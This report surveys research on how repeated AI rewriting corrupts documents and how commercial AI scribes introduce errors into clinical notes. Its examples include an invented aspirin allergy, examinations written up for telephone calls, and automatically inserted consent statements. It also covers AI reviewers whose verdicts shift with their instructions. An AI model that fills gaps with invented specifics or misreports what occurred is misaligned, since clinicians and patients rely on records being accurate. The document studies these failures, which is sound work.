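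The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, limits what later rewrites can repair. Let *Z* be the facts in the first note and *σₜ* the text after rewrite number *t*. If each rewrite draws only on the text before it, then *I*(*Z*; *σₜ*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *σₜ₋₁*), where *I* measures how much information a text carries about those facts. This amount cannot rise, so even a very capable model cannot recover a "not sure" that an earlier one dropped. *ConCise* (2026) applies the theorem to systems that keep rewriting a running summary as they read new documents. It concludes that early facts fade with every rewrite unless a later document repeats them. But the theorem also allows a perfect copy at every step, so only experiments can show how much information a real chain of rewrites loses.

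### The DELEGATE-52 benchmark

DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, tests what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly and no one checks the results. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used only reversible edits, so they did not have to write a correct answer for every step. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The same model then merges the files back into one ledger in date order, in a new session with no memory of the first. If the model made no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original.

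An edit and its reversal make one round trip, which counts as two interactions. The researchers ran ten round trips, each starting from the output of the one before, so that errors carried over. They used 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and crystallography. Each environment had real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten possible edits, and some related files that the model did not need.

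The *reconstruction score* after *k* interactions is RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version that comes back, and the similarity ranges from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100%. For each field, the team wrote a program that splits a document into its meaningful parts and compares those. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g loses many points, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg loses none.

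All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions the average loss was about 50%, and even the three best models lost an average of about a quarter. The table gives scores for those three models and three others. Its last column is a forecast that assumes every round trip preserves the same share of the document as the first.

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Forecast for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
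| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1 after ten round trips. It would have scored about 55 if every round trip had kept 94.2%, as the first did (0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55). Its loss per round trip fell from 5.8% in the first to about 1.6% in the last.

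One reason for the slowdown is that the edits repeat. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so models had to do some of them more than once. When the researchers gave GPT 5.4 the same edit in every round, its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. They suspect that ten different edits would have done more damage than their main results show. Record editing is probably closer to the varied case, since a handover, a letter and a summary are different tasks.

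Short tests are therefore poor predictors of how models perform over a long chain of edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, and the forecast puts them within two points of each other, but they finished nearly 16 points apart. The damage also continues after it slows. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models, none of their scores levelled off, and even the best model, GPT 5.4, fell below 60.

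### Rare, large failures

In individual runs, models completed some round trips almost perfectly and lost 10 to 30 points or more in others, although the averages suggest a small loss at each step. Drops of at least ten points in one round trip, which the researchers call critical failures, accounted for 86% of Claude 4.6 Opus's total loss and at least 80% of every other model's.

About half of the Opus runs (49.7%) had a critical failure by the end, and 13.7% had one in the first round trip. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 77% of runs would have failed by the tenth. The gap suggests that some documents and edits are much safer than others, and that the riskier ones tend to fail early. This makes a hospital's spot checks less informative than they seem, because most of the damage is in a few handovers. Someone who inspects three handovers from such a chain will probably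 miss those few and find nothing wrong.

Longer documents scored lower, and the gap widened with more interactions. In a separate experiment with GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after two interactions and 91.4 after 20, while those of about 10,000 tokens fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Irrelevant files had a similar effect. GPT 5.4 finished the main test at 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them. Patient charts are usually long, and much of their content is irrelevant to the question at hand.

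The four models the team tested did worse when they had tools to search, replace and run code, by 6 points on average at the end and by about 3 for GPT 5.4. With tools, they read two to five times as much text, and they often wrote out whole files even though they no longer needed to. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for 49%. The team had built only a basic set of tools, so the result is weak evidence of how a product designed for one kind of document would perform.

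### Altered content and the measures that miss it

Weak and strong models damage documents differently. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, before and after a round trip. They treated any shortfall as deletion and the remaining loss as altered content. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, whose damage was mostly altered content. This method misses a deletion when a model drops one entry and invents another, because the count stays the same. A second analysis, based on labelled failures, found a narrower range between models, with deletion at 28% to 43%.

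The shift matters for records because a reader may notice that a two-page report has shrunk to one page but miss a wrong dose in a report of the right length. Better models may therefore produce fewer errors, but ones that are harder to find.

General measures of similarity are not much help either. The team compared several with its field-by-field scores on about 4,600 pairs of similar length, so that missing pages could not reveal the errors. The best measure was a model judge, GPT 5.4, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the detailed scores, which corresponds to less than a quarter of the variation. Measures that count shared words or characters penalised harmless rewording. Embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked alike but differed in something important.

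*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) similarly found that general quality scores barely changed in a chain closer to hospital practice, where one model distorted clinical notes and another summarised them. The scores differed by about a tenth of a point or less from those for summaries of notes that had only been neutrally reworded. A hospital cannot determine from such scores whether the distortion did no harm or the measure failed to detect it.

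### What happens to certainty, facts and unusual values

Belem and colleagues tested whether repeated paraphrasing changes how certain a sentence sounds, which DELEGATE-52 does not measure. They had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. Across the models, the share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first pass and the fifth. The share that became less certain hardly changed, so the errors did not cancel out. If every pass had made 20% of the remaining sentences more certain, about 67% would have shifted by the fifth, so here too, extrapolating from the first pass overstates the later damage.

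Scientific sentences, by contrast, changed mostly in the first pass and little afterwards. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54), so the models had more uncertainty to reduce, though the researchers do not claim that this explains the difference. It is unknown whether people paraphrasing in a chain would do better.

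Repeated translation can badly distort plain facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one test, they used Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, to translate a news item through Thai. The original reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth pass, the item described a bus being fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added. The number 50,000 survived all 100 passes, so a check for that number alone would have missed the change in what it referred to.

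Mohamed and colleagues measured the drift by splitting each text into single facts and having another model check them against the original. With Llama on news articles, the share of supported facts fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points per pass through French and 1.8 through Thai. Chains that mixed several languages and models lost facts much faster, and by the tenth pass only 5% to 8% of facts were supported. Chains of English paraphrases drifted as well. Stricter instructions reduced the drift, and so did a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, although Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty in single rewrites. Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones, and few records are translated even four times.

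When a summary is itself summarised, unusual details can drift towards ordinary ones, which is a particular risk for incident reports. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with a long conversation about a software project that contained 20 unusual requirements, each stated once, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 is normal. A model summarised the conversation, more work was added, and the model then summarised the result, several times over. The requirements that changed moved towards the ordinary value. The paper also reports that 60% of specific facts disappeared in a related summarising test, though it is promoting its own storage system, which kept all of them. If clinical summaries behave similarly, a deliberately unusual dose could revert to the standard one, and the new text would look more plausible than the correct one.

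A fact can also be lost because of its position in the text, whatever its importance. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed a running summary that gpt-6-luna, a newer model, rewrote after every session. A line about a person's preferred skincare brand was 40% of the way through the text at session 8 and 93% of the way through at session 30. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the system cut off the end, and the line was gone by session 35. A yearly summary with a fixed length could lose a patient's allergy in the same way.

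### How far the results apply to records

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. The three researchers who built the benchmark wrote it in May, after their paper had drawn wide discussion. They note that real products often add checks, specialised tools and human oversight, which their basic tool set does not represent. They also stress that results depend heavily on the type of document. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% overall but less than 1% on average in Python code.

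The edits were also harder than most work on records. Splitting a ledger into files and merging it again affects every line, whereas a nurse's late entry usually adds just one. None of the documents was an incident file. The test was too easy in other respects. It used only reversible edits, which rules out ordinary summarising because that discards information on purpose. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the edit and so had less to undo. Models also did worse on natural prose, the form incident narratives take, than on repetitive, structured text. The scores are therefore better evidence of how damage builds up than of how much damage a hospital should expect.

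They are also becoming out of date. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and its final score was 71.5, compared with 14.7 for GPT 4o, which is 16 months older. Newer models probably lose less. However, the word-limit failure with gpt-6-luna came from the design of the system around the model, so a better model will not necessarily prevent it.

### Rewriting from the source

The most direct way to stop errors passing from one text to the next is to write the handover sheet, the referral letter and the yearly summary each from the original note, or from the earliest record that survives. If every rewrite keeps 95% of the facts that matter, about 86% remain after three rewrites in a row, while a summary written straight from the note keeps 95%. Separate rewrites also make errors easier to notice. If the letter and the handover sheet were both written from the note and they disagree, at least one is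 wrong. If one had been written from the other, both would contain the same mistake and there would be no disagreement to notice.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested what a model can still correct after an earlier conversation has settled on a wrong answer, such as a wrong total. Claude Opus corrected every case when the stored memory kept the original figures, but every model scored zero when the memory had dropped them. On arithmetic problems, an automatic method that stored source figures first scored 0.18 to 0.32 higher than an ordinary summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. It added essentially nothing on logic problems, because a good summary already contained the needed facts. Keeping the source helps most when a record depends on exact numbers, such as doses and alarm times.

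Going back to the source can also introduce errors, since a year of notes is long and models are less accurate on long texts. As a compromise, *ConCise* suggests writing a short conclusion for each new batch of material and never rewriting it. For a patient's chart, a model would write one dated entry per event from the source, and later summaries would draw on those entries instead of on each other. An error in an entry would persist but not grow. This works only if the organisation keeps the sources and earlier versions, and a hospital that receives a referral letter may not have access to the note it was based on.

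### Small edits and locked fields

When a model corrects one line of a record, it should not retype the rest, because it may change other text. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) measured this risk in a single pass by having models repair document source files that would not compile. The typical repair left the text intact, but 13.6% to 18.5% of successful repairs, depending on the model, lost or altered a material part of the document even though the file compiled. A form that checks only the format of a record would also accept this kind of damage.

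Readers seem to prefer a small edit to a rewrite where facts are at stake. *PatchWrite* (2026) compared a one-line edit with a rewritten section in 16 pairs of documents. Both versions fixed the fault, and readers chose the one-line edit every time when the facts had to stay the same. The comparison used ideal edits rather than a model's own, so it supports one-line edits as a format more than any particular tool.

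How software applies an edit also matters. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested 83 changes to configuration files, which hold the settings of computer systems. Claude Sonnet 5 got 77 right when it rewrote the whole file, and its results for the other 6 varied from run to run. When models instead listed the changed lines, strict software rejected most of the lists, and lenient software put 14% to 20% of the changes in the wrong place without warning. The method that worked was to have the model name only a field and its new value, and have ordinary code make the change without altering any other character. It misplaced none of the 83 changes, though in one kind of deliberately awkward file it edited the wrong line instead of refusing. Someone still has to check that the new value is right, because the code controls only where it goes.

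The same design allows an organisation to lock fields. It can keep times, doses, device readings, names and direct quotations outside the text that the model may edit, and software can copy them unchanged into each new document. If a locked value differs after a rewrite, the system should block the new document from being saved. The organisation should choose carefully what to lock, because locks also preserve mistakes. In the penicillin example, locking a field that reads "allergy: penicillin" would make the error permanent. The organisation should instead lock the patient's own sentence, including "not sure which drug".

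## What AI scribes get wrong in clinical notes

In the penicillin example, every later document took its facts from the admission note. Doctors increasingly have an AI scribe write the first draft of such notes, so a note can be wrong before anyone summarises or copies it. Published error rates for scribes' drafts range from 1.47% of sentences to 70% of notes. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how strictly they judged it. All of these rates describe the draft before a clinician corrects it.

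### From speech to a structured note

An AI scribe records the consultation, transcribes it, and has a language model write a note under set headings. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes, and their examples show what can go wrong in this process.

The recording holds only what people say aloud. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, finds it tender and doesn't say so, the software has no information about the tenderness. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet, that scribes systematically under-report unspoken examination findings and non-verbal cues. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions, presumably because the video showed the medicine boxes.

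AI scribes also make transcription errors, especially when there is background noise or people wear masks or talk over one another. Even very short sounds can matter a great deal, since "mm-hm" may be a patient's entire answer to a question about allergies. Drug names are easily confused because so many sound alike. When a doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin cream, one scribe wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth.

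The language model then omits some of the content, shortens the rest and sorts it under headings. Many notes use the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. In these notes, the heading shows a later reader whether a statement came from the patient or from an examination, so moving a sentence to another heading can make it false even if the wording stays the same.

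The table gives examples from the three products. Fox and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular steps, so the last column is an inference.

| In the consultation | In the draft note | Likely step |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | A definite aspirin allergy | Recording, then the model filled the gap |
| The doctor prescribes Cetraben | Cetirizine | Transcription |
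| The patient reports a temperature taken at home | 13.7 °C, listed as a measured vital sign | Transcription for the number, writing for the heading |
| A heart tracing (ECG) still has to be booked | ECG performed in clinic today | Writing |
| The doctor offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued | Writing |
| The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis | Writing |

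The invented aspirin allergy came from a consultation about chest pain. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it.

Better speech recognition would not remove all of these errors. One of the three products, labeled Scribe A in the paper, worked from finished transcripts, while Scribes B and C processed audio. Scribe A did no speech recognition, yet 21.3% of its notes had at least one verified failure, and every finding in the group of missing diagnoses came from it. The rates for B and C were about twice as high, at 40.4% and 42.3%. Speech recognition errors may explain some of that gap, but the products also differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank them.

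### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, of which 57 were recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors and 45 were American outpatient encounters. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two notes for each consultation, in different templates, and the other scribes produced one. A few notes were missing, which left 565. The team collected most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. None of the scribes had access to a patient's existing record.

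To find the errors, Claude Opus 5 first went through every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which come from different developers, then reviewed each of those candidates with the full note and transcript. They were instructed to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so at all. A candidate counted as an error if both models kept it, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

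This panel verified 618 findings, about one candidate in ten. They appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several of the twelve passes could flag the same mistake, the team estimates that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with verified findings was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and 18.3% for the consultations with planted details, so the planted details did not inflate the overall rate.

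| Largest groups of errors | Findings | Distinct errors (approx.) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Calendar date invented from words like "yesterday" | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| History from a remote consultation written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |

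In one medication error, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose, 500 mg up to four times a day. Among the invented identities, a man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and a patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. As in Usman's tests with required form fields, the products filled gaps with specific details instead of marking them as unknown. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would often have the name and the date already. Without those two groups of errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

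The invented examinations are more troubling, because an existing record would not prevent them. Scribes B and C both wrote physical findings into notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still has a physical-examination section describing the rash. Another doctor who reads it a week later will assume a colleague saw the rash, and may use the description to judge whether it has spread. The team could not calculate how often this happens, because remote consultations are not reliably labelled.

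One kind of error did not fit any published category. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and corrected this at once, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Notes from two products recorded the splint as applied. This differs from an ordinary fabrication because the clinician did say the words, but the software missed the correction. One of the two products, Scribe A, had the correction in its transcript. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is. People often correct themselves in speech, though, and a witness's correction matters just as much in an incident report.

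Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the panel had decided. One, a physician who co-wrote the paper, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Most of the 618 findings are therefore probably real errors. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected candidates mixed into their samples, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged. The census also excludes any error that none of the twelve passes proposed.

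### How the review instruction changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the instruction to reject. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, using the same model, transcripts and settings as before. The new instruction told the model to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

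| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction alone raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. The second review verified 902 candidates that the first had rejected under the strict standard, and rejected none that the first had verified. The difference was clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the panel verified 4.3% of candidates and the lenient review verified 88.5%, because a reviewer would usually want such text moved but can nearly always find a reason to call it harmless.

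The results also depended on which model reviewed the notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found failures in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed GPT-5.5's result, so a panel of reviewers isn't necessarily more neutral than a single reviewer.

We don't have a settled correct rate to compare these with. The two clinicians accepted candidates that had been rejected, which suggests that doctors' own standard is closer to the lenient one, but there were only 13 cases. Doctors also disagree with each other. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair (0.24, where 1 is perfect).

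A quoted error rate therefore means little without the instructions behind it, since a vendor could truthfully report failures in 28% or in 97% of the same notes. Fox and colleagues report that research teams at two vendors have found similar effects with their own products. One lowered its error rate from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. The other reported 24.4% with an automated reviewer and 6.2% with clinicians. A hospital might want to judge for itself whether an inference is "reasonable", particularly if its notes may end up in court.

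The standard can also change how products compare. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidate errors verified was four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital choosing between two scribes should have the same reviewers judge both on the same consultations, using one written standard. Finding and reviewing the errors in all 565 notes cost Fox and colleagues about $530 in model fees, so money is not much of an obstacle, but sample size may be. With 115 notes, the uncertainty range for the rate was 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products that differ by ten points.

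### Ontario's test of 20 approved products

A buyer can also have this evidence and give it very little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy a scribe. The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two health bodies then assessed the vendors' notes.

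Notes from all 20 approved vendors contained inaccuracies. Nine products fabricated content that nobody in the recording had discussed, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

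These figures are shares of vendors, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The audit used only two recordings, so all twelve vendors could have got the same word wrong, and it had no notes by human writers for comparison. It strongly suggests that such errors were common across the market, but it is weak evidence of how often a doctor would see one.

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor with no points for accuracy could still score 510, and it needed only 371 to pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to increase the weight of accuracy, saying that the mandatory and technical criteria together gave enough weight to accuracy, bias and security. In the mandatory stage, however, vendors only had to attest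 that their systems produced comprehensive notes. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

The test may even have made the products look better than they are. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises, unobserved, and signed a statement that they had not edited the results. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the notes. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations.

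The audit's counts are a poor guide to what a clinic would buy today. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the products that wrote those notes were more than a year old when the report came out in May 2026, and scribes have probably improved since. But the products that Fox and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026 still substituted drugs and invented findings. The age of the audited products also doesn't answer the criticism of the purchase itself, since the agency had the evaluators' comments when it approved these vendors.

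### Why the published figures differ

Studies of AI scribes differ in who finds the errors and what units they count them in. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports doctors' ratings of draft notes from their own visits, collected during a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, fabrications in 11.5%, and things said during the visit but wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 5.3%, a doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One such draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly said that a patient had diabetes.

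The doctors usually rated a note from memory within a few hours of the visit. They knew things no transcript contains, such as what they had meant to do. But a doctor who has forgotten a remark will not notice that the scribe left it out, so the 18% figure is probably too low. All 31 doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial AI scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while the scribe listened, then checked the draft note for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note across all 44. The residents had just read the script, so they were well placed to notice gaps. The scripts had also been cleaned up for clarity, which should have made the scribes'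 job easier than in a real clinic.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors by sentence instead of by note. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations in the same British collection that Fox and colleagues later used. Two doctors compared each of 450 notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

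| Study | What was tested | Who looked for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three products, 565 notes, 2026 | Language models with the transcript | 31.3% of notes with a verified failure |
| Taylor and colleagues | One product, 356 notes, 2024 | The doctor who saw the patient | 18% of notes with an omission, 11.5% with a fabrication |
| Biro and colleagues | Two products, 44 notes | Residents who had read the script aloud | 70% of notes with an error |
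| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 on transcripts, 450 notes | Two doctors per note, sentence by sentence | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |

The sentence rates look far better than the others mostly because a consultation has many sentences. The transcripts averaged about 110 sentences each, so 3.45% comes to 3.8 omissions per note, more than the 2.9 errors of all kinds that Biro and colleagues found. The 191 fabricated sentences could have affected up to 42% of the notes, depending on how they were distributed. The doctors rated 44% of the fabrications, but only 16.7% of the omissions, as major, meaning that they could alter diagnosis or treatment.

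Those averages also cover 18 different experiments with the prompt and the workflow. In one, Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript before it wrote the note. Over 25 notes, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an experiment that used a structured prompt. A hospital that changes its note template or prompt should therefore not assume that an earlier test still applies. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which used the prompts in its own product, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

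The studies disagree most about omissions. In Biro and colleagues' test, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In other audits that Fox and colleagues review, the share was 76% and 86%, but in their own census it was 23.1%. Their method explains much of the difference. Their strict panel verified 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but 6.1% of the proposed omissions, because people can disagree about how important a missing fact is. The panel also rejected a proposed omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections that the team examined. If the panel had verified omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

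The results are closer when measured as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% at Davis. The methods differed so much that this agreement proves little, but it does suggest that scribes were still leaving things out in 2026.

### Errors in notes that people write

Clinicians' own notes are far from complete, so scribes' error rates should be compared with those of human-written notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes had on average one error and four omissions each. Their GPT-4 notes averaged about 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, and the best configuration averaged about 0.1 fabrications and 2.2 omissions. That configuration produced three fabrications in total, two of them major, and no major omissions.

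On these figures, a well-tuned scribe makes fewer errors than a clinician. However, different reviewers judged the two sets of notes, and a change of reviewers alone can shift an error count by more than the difference between the two counts. The researchers also repeatedly adjusted the best configuration on a small set of consultations, so it might do worse on new ones. In a more direct comparison, some of the company's clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, and the team assessed these the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions.

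*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, also compared scribe notes with physicians' notes for the same encounters. The scribe came from Suki, a vendor that employed several of the researchers. Fox and colleagues report that reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, and reviewers may have counted details that the doctor knew but nobody said aloud. If so, the same standard would have inflated the scribe's rate too.

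The largest comparison independent of vendors is less favourable to AI scribes. Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary-care visits and gave the audio to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. The humans included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine (2026). HealthDay reports that 30 raters scored the notes out of 50 on a modified version of a standard quality scale, without knowing who had written each one.

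The human notes scored higher than the scribes' in all ten areas of the scale, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from fabrication. The gap varied greatly between visits. According to Federal Practitioner, the human notes for acute back pain averaged 43.8 and the scribes' 20.3. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives much closer scores for chest pain (42.2 to 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 to 32.8). According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks. The gap was wider with noise or masks, so the poorer scores may partly reflect problems with recording and transcription rather than with the writing.

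The quality score also depends on organisation and brevity, so a note can lose points even if everything in it is correct. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on the original scale had almost no correlation (0.07). Scores from six raters per visit are more consistent than one person's, and a gap of 23 points is unlikely to be noise, but smaller gaps are less reliable.

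The human note-takers also worked under artificial conditions. They wrote from a recording, with no patients waiting, so their notes were probably better than those a doctor types from memory after a full clinic. Ordinary medical records also have faults. In a study of hospital records that Fox and colleagues cite, 54% to 78% of the text repeated earlier notes, and copied text can carry an old finding into a new visit. The Fox census has no human-written notes. Until someone applies the same strict error count to current scribes' notes and clinicians' everyday notes, we won't know whether scribes are more or less accurate than doctors.

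### Advice and consent in the record

A clinical note is also evidence of what a patient was told, and some of the errors Fox and colleagues found make that evidence false. In one consultation, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The note recorded that the clinician had given that advice during this consultation. If the patient later had a serious bleed and complained that nobody had warned them, the note would be false evidence that this clinician had.

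A lawsuit alleges that Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, recorded visits with an AI scribe called Abridge without telling patients (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The complaint also says that the software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". In California, everyone in a confidential conversation has to agree before anyone records it. The complaint estimates that more than 100,000 patients may have been recorded.

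These are allegations, and Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. If they are true, the false statements would have a different cause from the errors described so far. A model that mistranscribes or compresses a conversation makes an error in one note, but a standard sentence that the software inserts automatically would put the same false statement into every note where nobody had asked. That sentence could also look more trustworthy than the rest of the note, because consistent wording across thousands of charts suggests a consistent procedure.

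The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes from a July appointment. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before being deleted. The audio might show whether anyone had asked for his consent, but the vendor may have deleted it before the lawsuit, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* dates to late November.

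## Incident reports, machine logs and the search for causes

An error in an incident report can endanger people elsewhere, unlike one in a clinical note, which mainly endangers the patient described, because organisations use incident reports to decide what to change. A manager or investigator reads a report within days to find out what happened and what needs fixing immediately. An analyst then codes it by type, severity and cause, and adds it to statistics that show which problems are growing. If the event seems instructive, a safety team also uses the report to warn other wards, plants or airlines.

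In the pump report, the model rewrote the nurse's "on 12, not 2" as a rate of 12 instead of the prescribed 2. An investigator who reads this will ask who entered the wrong rate, and may return the pump to the ward without examining it. The analyst codes the event as a programming error by staff, and other hospitals receive a reminder to check pump rates against the prescription. If the pump had changed its own rate, nobody in this chain has a reason to examine it, and every hospital with the same device keeps using it.

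The mistake also becomes harder to correct at each step. The investigator can still phone the nurse, but the analyst has only a code in a column, and the other hospitals have only a one-page notice.

### Causes that the reporter never gave

Safety teams have far more reports than they can read, so they have begun to use models to extract causes from them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula ran Gemma-2 on 10,063 reports from 2006 to 2023 in CIRRNET, the Swiss national database of critical incidents in healthcare. Because the reports often contain sensitive data, the researchers chose a small open-weight model that a hospital's quality department could run on a laptop. They instructed it to use only the text of each report to name the event, its cause and any contributing factors, meaning secondary conditions that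 made the event more likely or more serious.

One of the researchers then checked the results for 100 randomly selected reports by hand.

| Extracted item | Correct | Incorrect | Incomplete | Supplied although the report gave none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
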